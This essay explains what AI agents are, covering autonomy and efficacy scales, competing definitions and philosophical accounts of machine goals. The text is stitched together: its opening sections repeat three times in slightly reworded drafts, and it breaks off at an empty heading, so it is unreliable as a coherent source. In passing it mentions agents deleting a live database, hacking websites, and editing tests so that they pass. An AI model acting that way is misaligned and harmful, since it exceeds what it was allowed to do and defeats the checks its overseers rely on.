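# AI agents: how they pursue goals on their own, and how fast their spread could change society

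## What separates an agent from a system that answers questions

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and chooses and takes a series of actions towards it, using the result of each action to choose the next. A question-answering system returns one reply and stops, and a person decides what, if anything, to do with it. Most agents sold in 2025 and 2026 have a language model at their centre, often the same model that answers questions in a chatbot, so the difference lies mostly in what is built around the model and in whether the system or a person takes the next step.

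Asked to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon for under €600, a chatbot replies with a sensible plan that covers which airlines fly the route, which district to stay in and how to book. The traveller then opens the airline's website and does the work. An agent with a web browser searches for flights itself, compares them against the budget, picks one and fills in the passenger details. If the flight sells out before the payment page loads, the chatbot's plan is out of date, and nothing happens until the traveller notices. The agent reads the error message, searches again, finds that a flight to Porto plus a train costs less than the next direct flight, and pays for both, perhaps after asking the traveller to approve the purchase.

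*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) uses the stock example of travel to distinguish a system that writes an itinerary from one that also books it and checks it against the traveller's other plans. Agents that book travel are already real products. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes Muse, an agent with its own browser that Meta launched in September 2026 for jobs such as sending emails and booking travel. The difference also affects how these systems cause harm. A chatbot's bad output often does damage only once a person acts on it, for instance by deploying malicious code that the model wrote. An agent can do the damage directly, like the system in *The AI Agent Index* (2025) that hacks websites on its own.

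A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*). Ordinary software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. On its own, this process only generates text. To buy a train ticket, the model also needs a harness, which is software that carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds the results back as more text.

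A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, gives a simple scoring rule for navigation. A failed attempt scores 0. A successful attempt scores ℓ / max(p, ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the route taken, so an agent that reaches its destination by a route twice as long as necessary scores half a point.

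An institution is a lasting body or set of rules that organises what people do, such as a court, a firm, a university or a profession. Social change means a lasting change in how institutions work or in what people do within them. Travel agencies closing or airlines redesigning their websites for software customers would count as social change, but one traveller saving an hour would not.

### Four dimensions

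In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and identified four properties, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. Goal complexity covers how many steps, subgoals and trade-offs a goal involves, and generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. The "principal" in the table is whoever the agent acts for.

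| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes, changes nothing | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task; the rest under direct oversight | Minor effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Several automated tasks; principal ready to step in at any time | Minor effects by way of people, or larger ones in a simulation | One goal, longer sequence of actions | A family of closely related tasks |
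| 3 | Most tasks; principal supplies critical decisions | Minor physical effects, or larger ones by way of people, or full control of a simulation | Subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different skills |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Larger physical effects, or sweeping ones by way of people | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human thought |
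| 5 | All tasks, with no oversight | Sweeping control of a physical environment | Generates its own goals without limit | Every human cognitive task |

Three systems show how the scale works. The first is a plain chatbot, for which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored ChatGPT-3.5 without tools. The second is a fixed workflow, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps and a model performs one of them. For example, a shop's software might pass each incoming email to a model, get back a label such as "refund" or "complaint", and forward the email to the matching department. The third is a coding agent, which can examine code, find an error, write a fix and run the tests. The closest system that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored is Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools. They did not score a workflow, so the workflow row applies their level descriptions to the shop's software.

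| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed workflow | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Autonomy here means how much an agent does without a person directing or approving each step. The shop's workflow scores low on it, even though the software may run all night with nobody watching, because the programmer directed every step in advance and the model decides only which label to return. The same model's scores would jump in a harness with a browser and a payment card. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that one underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on its environment and tools.

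The coding agent's autonomy also depends on how closely the developer supervises it. It operates at level 2 or 3 when the developer approves every command, and closer to level 4 when the developer leaves it alone for an afternoon in a sealed-off copy of the code.

The efficacy scale has no category for some of what current agents do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide environments into simulated ones, "mediated" ones (where the system affects the real world only through people) and physical ones (where it handles tangible objects). An agent that deletes a company's live database fits none of these, because the database is not a simulation, the agent did not act through a person, and no tangible object moved. They gave Claude with tools a 3 on the grounds that it acts mainly through people, with some capacity to act directly on other software. That score is probably too low for an agent with permission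 to change working systems.

### Where the definitions disagree

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency: underspecification (the degree to which it can reach a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact (the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between), goal-directedness and long-term planning. In the paper's example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the summary. A more agentic system needs only the topic, so the person no longer has to choose which papers matter and may not be able to.

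Lassiter and Bent classify agents along five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which means staying consistent in memory, context and intent over time. These lists overlap a good deal, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give generality its own scale, while Chan and colleagues leave it out of their four characteristics. Only Lassiter and Bent treat learning as a full dimension. Many present agents do poorly on it because the model inside usually stays fixed while it works and keeps nothing from a run unless the software around it saves notes.

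Autonomy is the most troublesome term. Chan and colleagues avoid it because they think it lumps separate things together. Many factory robots run for long stretches with no operator, yet they affect only the product in front of them, so on this account they have autonomy but no agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one part of agency. I expect both groups would judge the robot the same way, though, since it would score near the bottom for goal complexity and generality.

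## What separates an agent from a system that answers questions

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal and takes a series of actions towards it, using the result of each action to choose the next. A question-answering system returns one reply and stops, and a person decides what, if anything, to do with it. Most agents that companies sold in 2025 and 2026 are built around a language model, often the same one that answers questions in a chatbot. The difference is therefore mostly in the software around the model and in whether the system or a person takes the next step.

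A traveller might ask an AI system to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon for under €600. A chatbot replies with a sensible plan that covers which airlines fly the route, which district to stay in and how to book. The traveller then opens the airline's website and makes the booking. An agent with a web browser searches for flights itself, compares them against the budget, picks one and fills in the passenger details. If the flight sells out before the payment page loads, the chatbot's plan is out of date, and nothing happens until the traveller notices. The agent reads the error message, searches again, finds that a flight to Porto plus a train costs less than the next direct flight, and pays for both, perhaps after asking the traveller to approve the purchase.

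Travel is the usual example of the difference. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) uses it to separate a system that writes an itinerary from one that also books it and checks it against the traveller's other plans. Agents that book travel are now real products. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes Muse, an agent with its own browser that Meta launched in September 2026 for jobs such as sending emails and booking travel. The difference also affects how these systems can cause harm. A chatbot's bad output often does damage only once a person acts on it, for instance by deploying malicious code that the model wrote, whereas an agent can do the damage directly. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) gives the example of a system that hacks websites on its own.

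A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*). Ordinary software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. On its own, a model can only produce text this way. To buy a train ticket, it needs a harness, which is software that carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds the results back as more text.

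A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, gives a simple scoring rule for navigation. A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores ℓ / max(p, ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the route taken. An agent that arrives by a route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5.

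An institution is a lasting body or set of rules that organises what people do, such as a court, firm, university or profession. Social change means a lasting change in how institutions work or in what people do within them. Travel agencies closing, or airlines redesigning their websites to serve software agents as customers, would be social change, but one traveller saving an hour would not.

### Four dimensions

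In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and drew four properties from them, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. Goal complexity covers how many steps, subgoals and trade-offs a goal involves, and generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. The "principal" in the table is whoever the agent acts for.

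| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes, changes nothing | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task; the rest under direct oversight | Minor effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Several automated tasks; principal ready to step in at any time | Minor effects by way of people, or larger ones in a simulation | One goal, longer sequence of actions | A family of closely related tasks |
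| 3 | Most tasks; principal supplies critical decisions | Minor physical effects, or larger ones by way of people, or full control of a simulation | Subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different skills |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Larger physical effects, or sweeping ones by way of people | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human thought |
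| 5 | All tasks, with no oversight | Sweeping control of a physical environment | Generates its own goals without limit | Every human cognitive task |

Three systems show how the scale works. The first is a plain chatbot, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored. The second is a fixed workflow, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps and a model carries out one of them. For example, a shop's software might pass each incoming email to a model, get back a label such as "refund" or "complaint", and forward the email to the matching department. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not score a workflow, so its row is based on applying their level descriptions to the shop example. The third is a coding agent, which can examine code, find an error, write a fix and run the tests. Its row uses their scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 Anthropic model that is the closest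 system they scored.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed workflow | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The workflow scores low on autonomy, even though the shop's software may run all night with nobody watching, because the programmer directed every step in advance. Autonomy in the useful sense is how much an agent does without a person directing or approving each step, and the model in the workflow decides only which label to return. The same model would get much higher scores in a harness with a browser and a payment card. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, one underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on its environment and its tools.

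The coding agent's autonomy also varies with how closely a developer supervises it. It works at level 2 or 3 when the developer approves every command, and closer to level 4 when left alone for an afternoon in a sealed-off copy of the code.

The efficacy scale has no category for the direct changes that current agents can make to live software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide environments into simulated ones, "mediated" ones (where the system affects the real world only through people) and physical ones (where it handles tangible objects). An agent that deletes a company's live database fits none of these, because the database is not a simulation, no person mediated the deletion, and no tangible object moved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude with tools a 3 because it acts mainly through people, with some ability to act directly on other software. That score is probably too low for an agent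 with permission to change working systems.

### Where the definitions disagree

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) named four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency: underspecification (the degree to which it can reach a goal without being told how), directness of impact (the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between), goal-directedness and long-term planning. In their example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the summary. A more agentic system does this work when given only the topic, so the person no longer has to choose which papers matter and may no longer be able to.

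Lassiter and Bent sort the field into five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which means staying consistent in memory, context and intent over time. The lists overlap a good deal, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give generality its own scale, while Chan and colleagues don't include it among their characteristics. Only Lassiter and Bent treat learning as a full dimension. This counts against many current agents, because the model inside usually stays fixed while the agent works and keeps nothing from a run unless the harness saves notes.

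Autonomy is the most disputed part of the definition. Chan and colleagues leave it off their list because they think the word covers several separate things. Many factory robots run for long stretches with no operator but affect only the product in front of them, so on this account they have autonomy but no agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one part of agency. The disagreement is fairly small, since such a robot would still score near the bottom of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales for goal complexity and generality.

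Companies also disagree, as the shop's workflow shows. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which the workflow arguably meets. Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which excludes the workflow. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which covers both the workflow and a thermostat. Singapore's January 2026 framework for governing agents describes them as systems that plan and act over several steps with some independence. Raji and Bashir note that its drafters concede in the same passage that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

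People have long been confused about what the word "agent" means. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the British judge Lord Herschell, who complained in 1897 that "no word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'". In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings called the question of what an agent is embarrassing for their own field, a remark that *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) repeats with some sympathy. The confusion now causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent point to a 2026 study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

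*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposes minimum requirements for calling a system an agent and places systems that meet them on a spectrum. A sensible threshold is whether the model chooses the next step. In question answering the user chooses it, and in a fixed workflow the programmer chose it beforehand.

Systems above the threshold differ in how much agency they have, and no single scale can rank them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, a 3 for autonomy and ChatGPT-3.5 a 2, but they score ChatGPT-3.5 higher on the other three dimensions. Which of the two is more of an agent depends on the purpose of the comparison.

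### What it means for a machine to pursue a goal

All these definitions rely on the word "goal", which raises the question of what a goal is for a machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, ties goals to prediction. He describes three ways an observer can predict what a thing will do. The observer can work from its physics, or from its design, as people do when they trust an alarm clock to ring without knowing what is inside. The third way is to take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. On this view, the thing's goal is whatever goal appears in the account that best predicts its behaviour.

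By this standard, anything could count as an agent. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett answers that the stance is justified only when it improves our predictions. With the lectern it doesn't, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put.

The thermostat is a harder case, and Dennett counts it just barely, as a "degenerate" example of a system with beliefs. It has perhaps half a dozen states that an observer could call beliefs, and these are hardly about heat at all, since the same mechanism wired to other equipment could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it a way to see when occupants are shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. As the thermostat gains abilities, its mechanism suits fewer other jobs,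 and its states become more truly about the temperature of this room.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would not attribute goals to a thermostat, because it has only one trigger and one response. Bennett's "unity condition" allows talk of goals only where such talk unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical, stimulus and response explain everything. But if it gets food in many different ways, after many different cues, then "it is after food" describes a pattern that no list of triggers would capture.

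A coding agent passes both Dennett's test and Bennett's. When told to repair a broken login page, it may edit a file, install a missing package or correct a setting. All these actions have in common is that each might make the login work. An observer who knows the goal can predict a good deal about the agent's behavior that nobody could predict by inspecting the billions of numbers inside the model.

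Under the intentional stance, a system counts as an agent if that description fits its behaviour. To exclude accidental fits, such as a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents causally, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock doesn't qualify because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

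In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The ice is slippery, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75, these two results swap and left becomes the better choice. Whether the mouse switches to left when it learns of the change shows whether it was aiming at the cheese or simply going right.

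In the same experiment on the thermostat, the heater is swapped for a cooler. The thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. They say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts even though the trained system, once frozen, generally does not.

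I think a coding agent still counts as an agent, even though its language model also stops changing once training ends.

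## What separates an agent from a system that answers questions

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and takes a series of actions towards it, using the result of each to choose the next. A question-answering system returns one reply and stops, and a person decides what, if anything, to do with it. Most of the agents companies sold in 2025 and 2026 are built around a language model, often the same one that answers questions in a chatbot. The difference therefore lies mostly in what surrounds the model and in whether the system or a person takes the next step.

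If a traveller asks a chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon for under €600, it replies with a sensible plan covering which airlines fly the route, which district to stay in and how to book. The traveller then has to do the booking. An agent with a web browser searches for flights, compares them against the budget, picks one and fills in the passenger details. If the flight sells out before the payment page loads, the chatbot's plan is out of date, and nothing happens until the traveller notices. The agent reads the error message, searches again, finds that a flight to Porto plus a train costs less than the next direct flight, and pays for both, perhaps after asking the traveller to approve the purchase.

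*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) uses the stock example of travel to distinguish a system that writes an itinerary from one that also books it and checks it against the traveller's other plans. Products of this second kind now exist. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes Muse, an agent with its own browser that Meta launched in September 2026 for jobs such as sending emails and booking travel. The difference also affects how a system can cause harm. A chatbot's bad output often does damage only once a person acts on it, for instance by deploying malicious code that the model wrote, whereas an agent can do the damage directly. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) gives the example of a system that hacks websites on its own.

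A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text. It outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*). Ordinary software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. This only produces text, so to buy a train ticket the model also needs a harness, the software that carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds the results back as more text.

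A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, gives a simple scoring rule for navigation. A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores ℓ / max(p, ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the route taken. An agent that arrives by a route twice as long as necessary therefore scores 0.5.

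An institution is a lasting body or set of rules that organises what people do, such as a court, a firm, a university or a profession. Social change means a lasting change in how institutions work or in what people do within them. Travel agencies closing, or airlines redesigning their websites for software that buys tickets, would be social change, but one traveller saving an hour would not.

### Four dimensions

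In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and identified four properties, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. Goal complexity covers how many steps, subgoals and trade-offs a goal involves, and generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. The "principal" in the table is whoever the agent acts for.

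| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes, changes nothing | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task; the rest under direct oversight | Minor effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Several automated tasks; principal ready to step in at any time | Minor effects by way of people, or larger ones in a simulation | One goal, longer sequence of actions | A family of closely related tasks |
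| 3 | Most tasks; principal supplies critical decisions | Minor physical effects, or larger ones by way of people, or full control of a simulation | Subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different skills |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Larger physical effects, or sweeping ones by way of people | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human thought |
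| 5 | All tasks, with no oversight | Sweeping control of a physical environment | Generates its own goals without limit | Every human cognitive task |

Three systems show how the scale works. The first is a plain chatbot, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored. The second is a fixed workflow, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps and a model carries out one of them. For example, a shop's software might send each incoming email to a model, get back a label such as "refund" or "complaint", and forward the email to the matching department. The third is a coding agent, which can examine code, find an error, write a fix and run the tests. Its row uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 Anthropic model that is the closest system they scored. They did not score a workflow, so the workflow's row applies their level descriptions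 to the shop example.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed workflow | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Autonomy in the useful sense is how much an agent does without a person directing or approving each step. The workflow scores low, even though the shop's software may run all night with nobody watching, because the programmer directed every step in advance and the model decides only which label to return. The same model would have much higher scores in a harness with a browser and a payment card. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on its environment and tools.

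The coding agent's autonomy also depends on how closely a developer supervises it. It operates at level 2 or 3 if the developer approves every command, but closer to level 4 if left alone for an afternoon in a sealed-off copy of the code.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale has no category for acting directly on real software, as current agents do. It divides environments into simulated ones, "mediated" ones (where the system affects the real world only through people) and physical ones (where it handles tangible objects). An agent that deletes a company's live database fits none of these, because the database is real, the agent did not act through a person, and no tangible object moved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude with tools a 3 because they judged that it acts mainly through people, with some capacity to act directly on other software. That score is probably too low for an agent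 with permission to change working systems.

### Where the definitions disagree

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency: goal-directedness, long-term planning, underspecification (the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how) and directness of impact (the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between). In the paper's example, a person using a search engine for a literature review types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the summary. A more agentic system needs only the topic. The person no longer has to choose which papers matter, and may no longer be able to.

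Lassiter and Bent sort the field into five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency in memory, context and intent over time). The lists overlap a good deal, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give generality its own scale, while Chan and colleagues do not include it among their characteristics. Only Lassiter and Bent treat learning as a full dimension, which counts against many current agents because the underlying model usually does not change while it works and keeps nothing from a run unless the harness saves notes.

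Autonomy is the most disputed part of the definition. Chan and colleagues leave it off their list because they think the word combines separate things. Many factory robots run for long stretches with no operator but affect only the product in front of them, so on this account they have autonomy but no agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one part of agency. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since the robots would still score near the bottom of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales for goal complexity and generality.

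Companies also disagree about whether a system like the shop's workflow is an agent. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which the workflow arguably meets. Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which excludes the workflow. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes both the workflow and a thermostat. Singapore's January 2026 framework for governing agents identifies them by some independent planning and action over several steps. As Raji and Bashir note, its drafters concede in the same passage that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

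People have used the word "agent" loosely for more than a century. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) quotes the British judge Lord Herschell, who complained in 1897 that "no word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'". In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings called the question of what an agent is embarrassing for their field, a remark repeated in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). The confusion now causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent point to a 2026 study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

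Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes minimum requirements for a system to count as an agent and places systems that meet them on a spectrum. A sensible threshold is whether the model chooses the next step. In question answering the user chooses it, and in a fixed workflow the programmer chose it beforehand.

Systems above the threshold can be more or less agentic, but they can't be ranked on a single scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, a 3 for autonomy and ChatGPT-3.5 a 2, but ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher on the other three dimensions. Which of the two is more of an agent depends on the purpose of the comparison.

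### What it means for a machine to pursue a goal

All these definitions rely on the word "goal", which raises the question of what the word means for a machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, ties goals to the ways an observer can predict what a thing will do. The observer can work from its physics, or from its design, as people do when they trust an alarm clock to ring without knowing what is inside. The observer can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. On this view, the thing's goal is whatever goal appears in the account that best predicts its behaviour.

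This could make everything count as an agent. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett answers that the stance has to improve our predictions, and it doesn't do so for the lectern, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put.

The thermostat is a harder case. Dennett just barely counts it as having beliefs, and calls it "degenerate". It has perhaps half a dozen states that an observer could call beliefs, and these are hardly about heat, since the same mechanism wired to other equipment could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines a thermostat that can see when occupants are shivering, knows some geography, and can choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. As the thermostat gains abilities, its mechanism would suit fewer other jobs, and its states would become more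 truly about the temperature of this room.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would not attribute goals to a thermostat. Bennett's "unity condition" allows talk of goals only where it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal that waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical fails this condition, as a thermostat does, because one trigger and one response fully explain the behavior. By contrast, if an animal gets food in many different ways, after many different cues, then "it is after food" describes a pattern that a list of triggers would miss.

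A coding agent passes both Dennett's test and Bennett's. An agent told to repair a broken login page may edit a file, install a missing package or correct a setting. The only thing these actions have in common is that each might make the login work. An observer who knows the goal can predict much of the agent's behavior that nobody could predict by inspecting the billions of numbers inside the model.

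Under the intentional stance, a system counts as an agent whenever describing it as one fits its behavior. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition meant to exclude accidental fits, such as a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't qualify because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

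Their worked example is a mouse on the middle of three squares in a row. The ice is slippery, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75, these probabilities swap and left becomes the better choice. Whether the mouse switches to left after learning of the change shows whether it was aiming for the cheese or just going right.

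The same experiment can be run on the thermostat by swapping the heater for a cooler. The thermostat would still switch the machine on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. They treat most systems that learn by trial and error the same way, because the training process adapts but the system it produces generally does not once training stops.

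A coding agent can still qualify as an agent even though its language model is also frozen once training ends. Kenton and colleagues count humans as clear cases of agents partly because it is easy to tell a human, in words, that an action now has different consequences, and the same is true of a coding agent. If it is told that the usual "deploy" command now erases the server, a competent one will look for another route without retraining. It fails to adapt only when it isn't told about the change, as a person would.

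Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, navigate grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. Then the researchers removed the door, which left the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Goal pursuit, like the rest of agency, therefore comes in degrees, since most of the key-fetching depended on what the key was for, but some of it happened even when the key had no use.

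In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals inside a 32-billion-parameter coding model. They gave it lists of two to four sub-tasks and found an internal trace of the next one in 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the current position. Three tokens before the model began a sub-task, they could turn this trace into a plain-English description that a second model judged correct more than 90% of the time, with credit for partial matches. When they moved the trace from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++, in quite different code. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the goal exists only in the observer's description. According to the researchers, the model keeps re-reading the task, compares it with the work so far, and derives the current sub-goal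 afresh, rather than holding the goal in mind as a person might.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of this amounts to an objective measurement. The mouse could be described as wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and each description fits. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model suits the system. A coding agent raises the same problem, because "fix the bug" and "make the tests pass" predict the same behaviour until the agent finds that it can edit the tests. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may do equally well, but holds that whether an interpretation succeeds is still a matter of fact. That seems right, and it is enough for deciding how far to trust an agent with a payment card, but it does not settle whether the machine has real intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns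 against reading real intentions into the intentional stance, although Dennett himself thought that being reliably predictable in this way was all there was to having beliefs.

### Whose goals are they?

One objection is that the goals belong to the user or to whoever built the system, and that the agent is only an elaborate instrument. Popa (2021) defends a version of this in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, granting that AI systems can identify and pursue goals but arguing that they depend on the human goals and values that went into their design, and therefore cannot bear moral responsibility. Sen Sharma and colleagues' findings lend the objection some support, since their model repeatedly returned to the user's text to determine what to do. But their prompts also listed the sub-tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that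 has to come up with its own.

Even when a user supplies the goal, most of what an agent does is set its own subgoals. Suppose a traveller asks for a trip to Lisbon for under €600, and the agent routes them through Porto, books a train and gives their passport number to a ticket site they have never heard of. The traveller asked for none of these steps, and a different agent with the same instruction might have chosen others. Chan and colleagues' underspecification measures this gap between what the user asked for and what the system had to decide. Human agents, such as lawyers and estate agents, also work towards somebody else's ends, and their clients still care a great deal how they do it.

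None of this refutes Popa on responsibility. Chan and colleagues insist that AI agency is real, but also that it shifts no moral responsibility away from people. They compare this to an employer's liability for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The employer's liability doesn't mean that the employee decided nothing.

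## How an agent carries out a task, step by step

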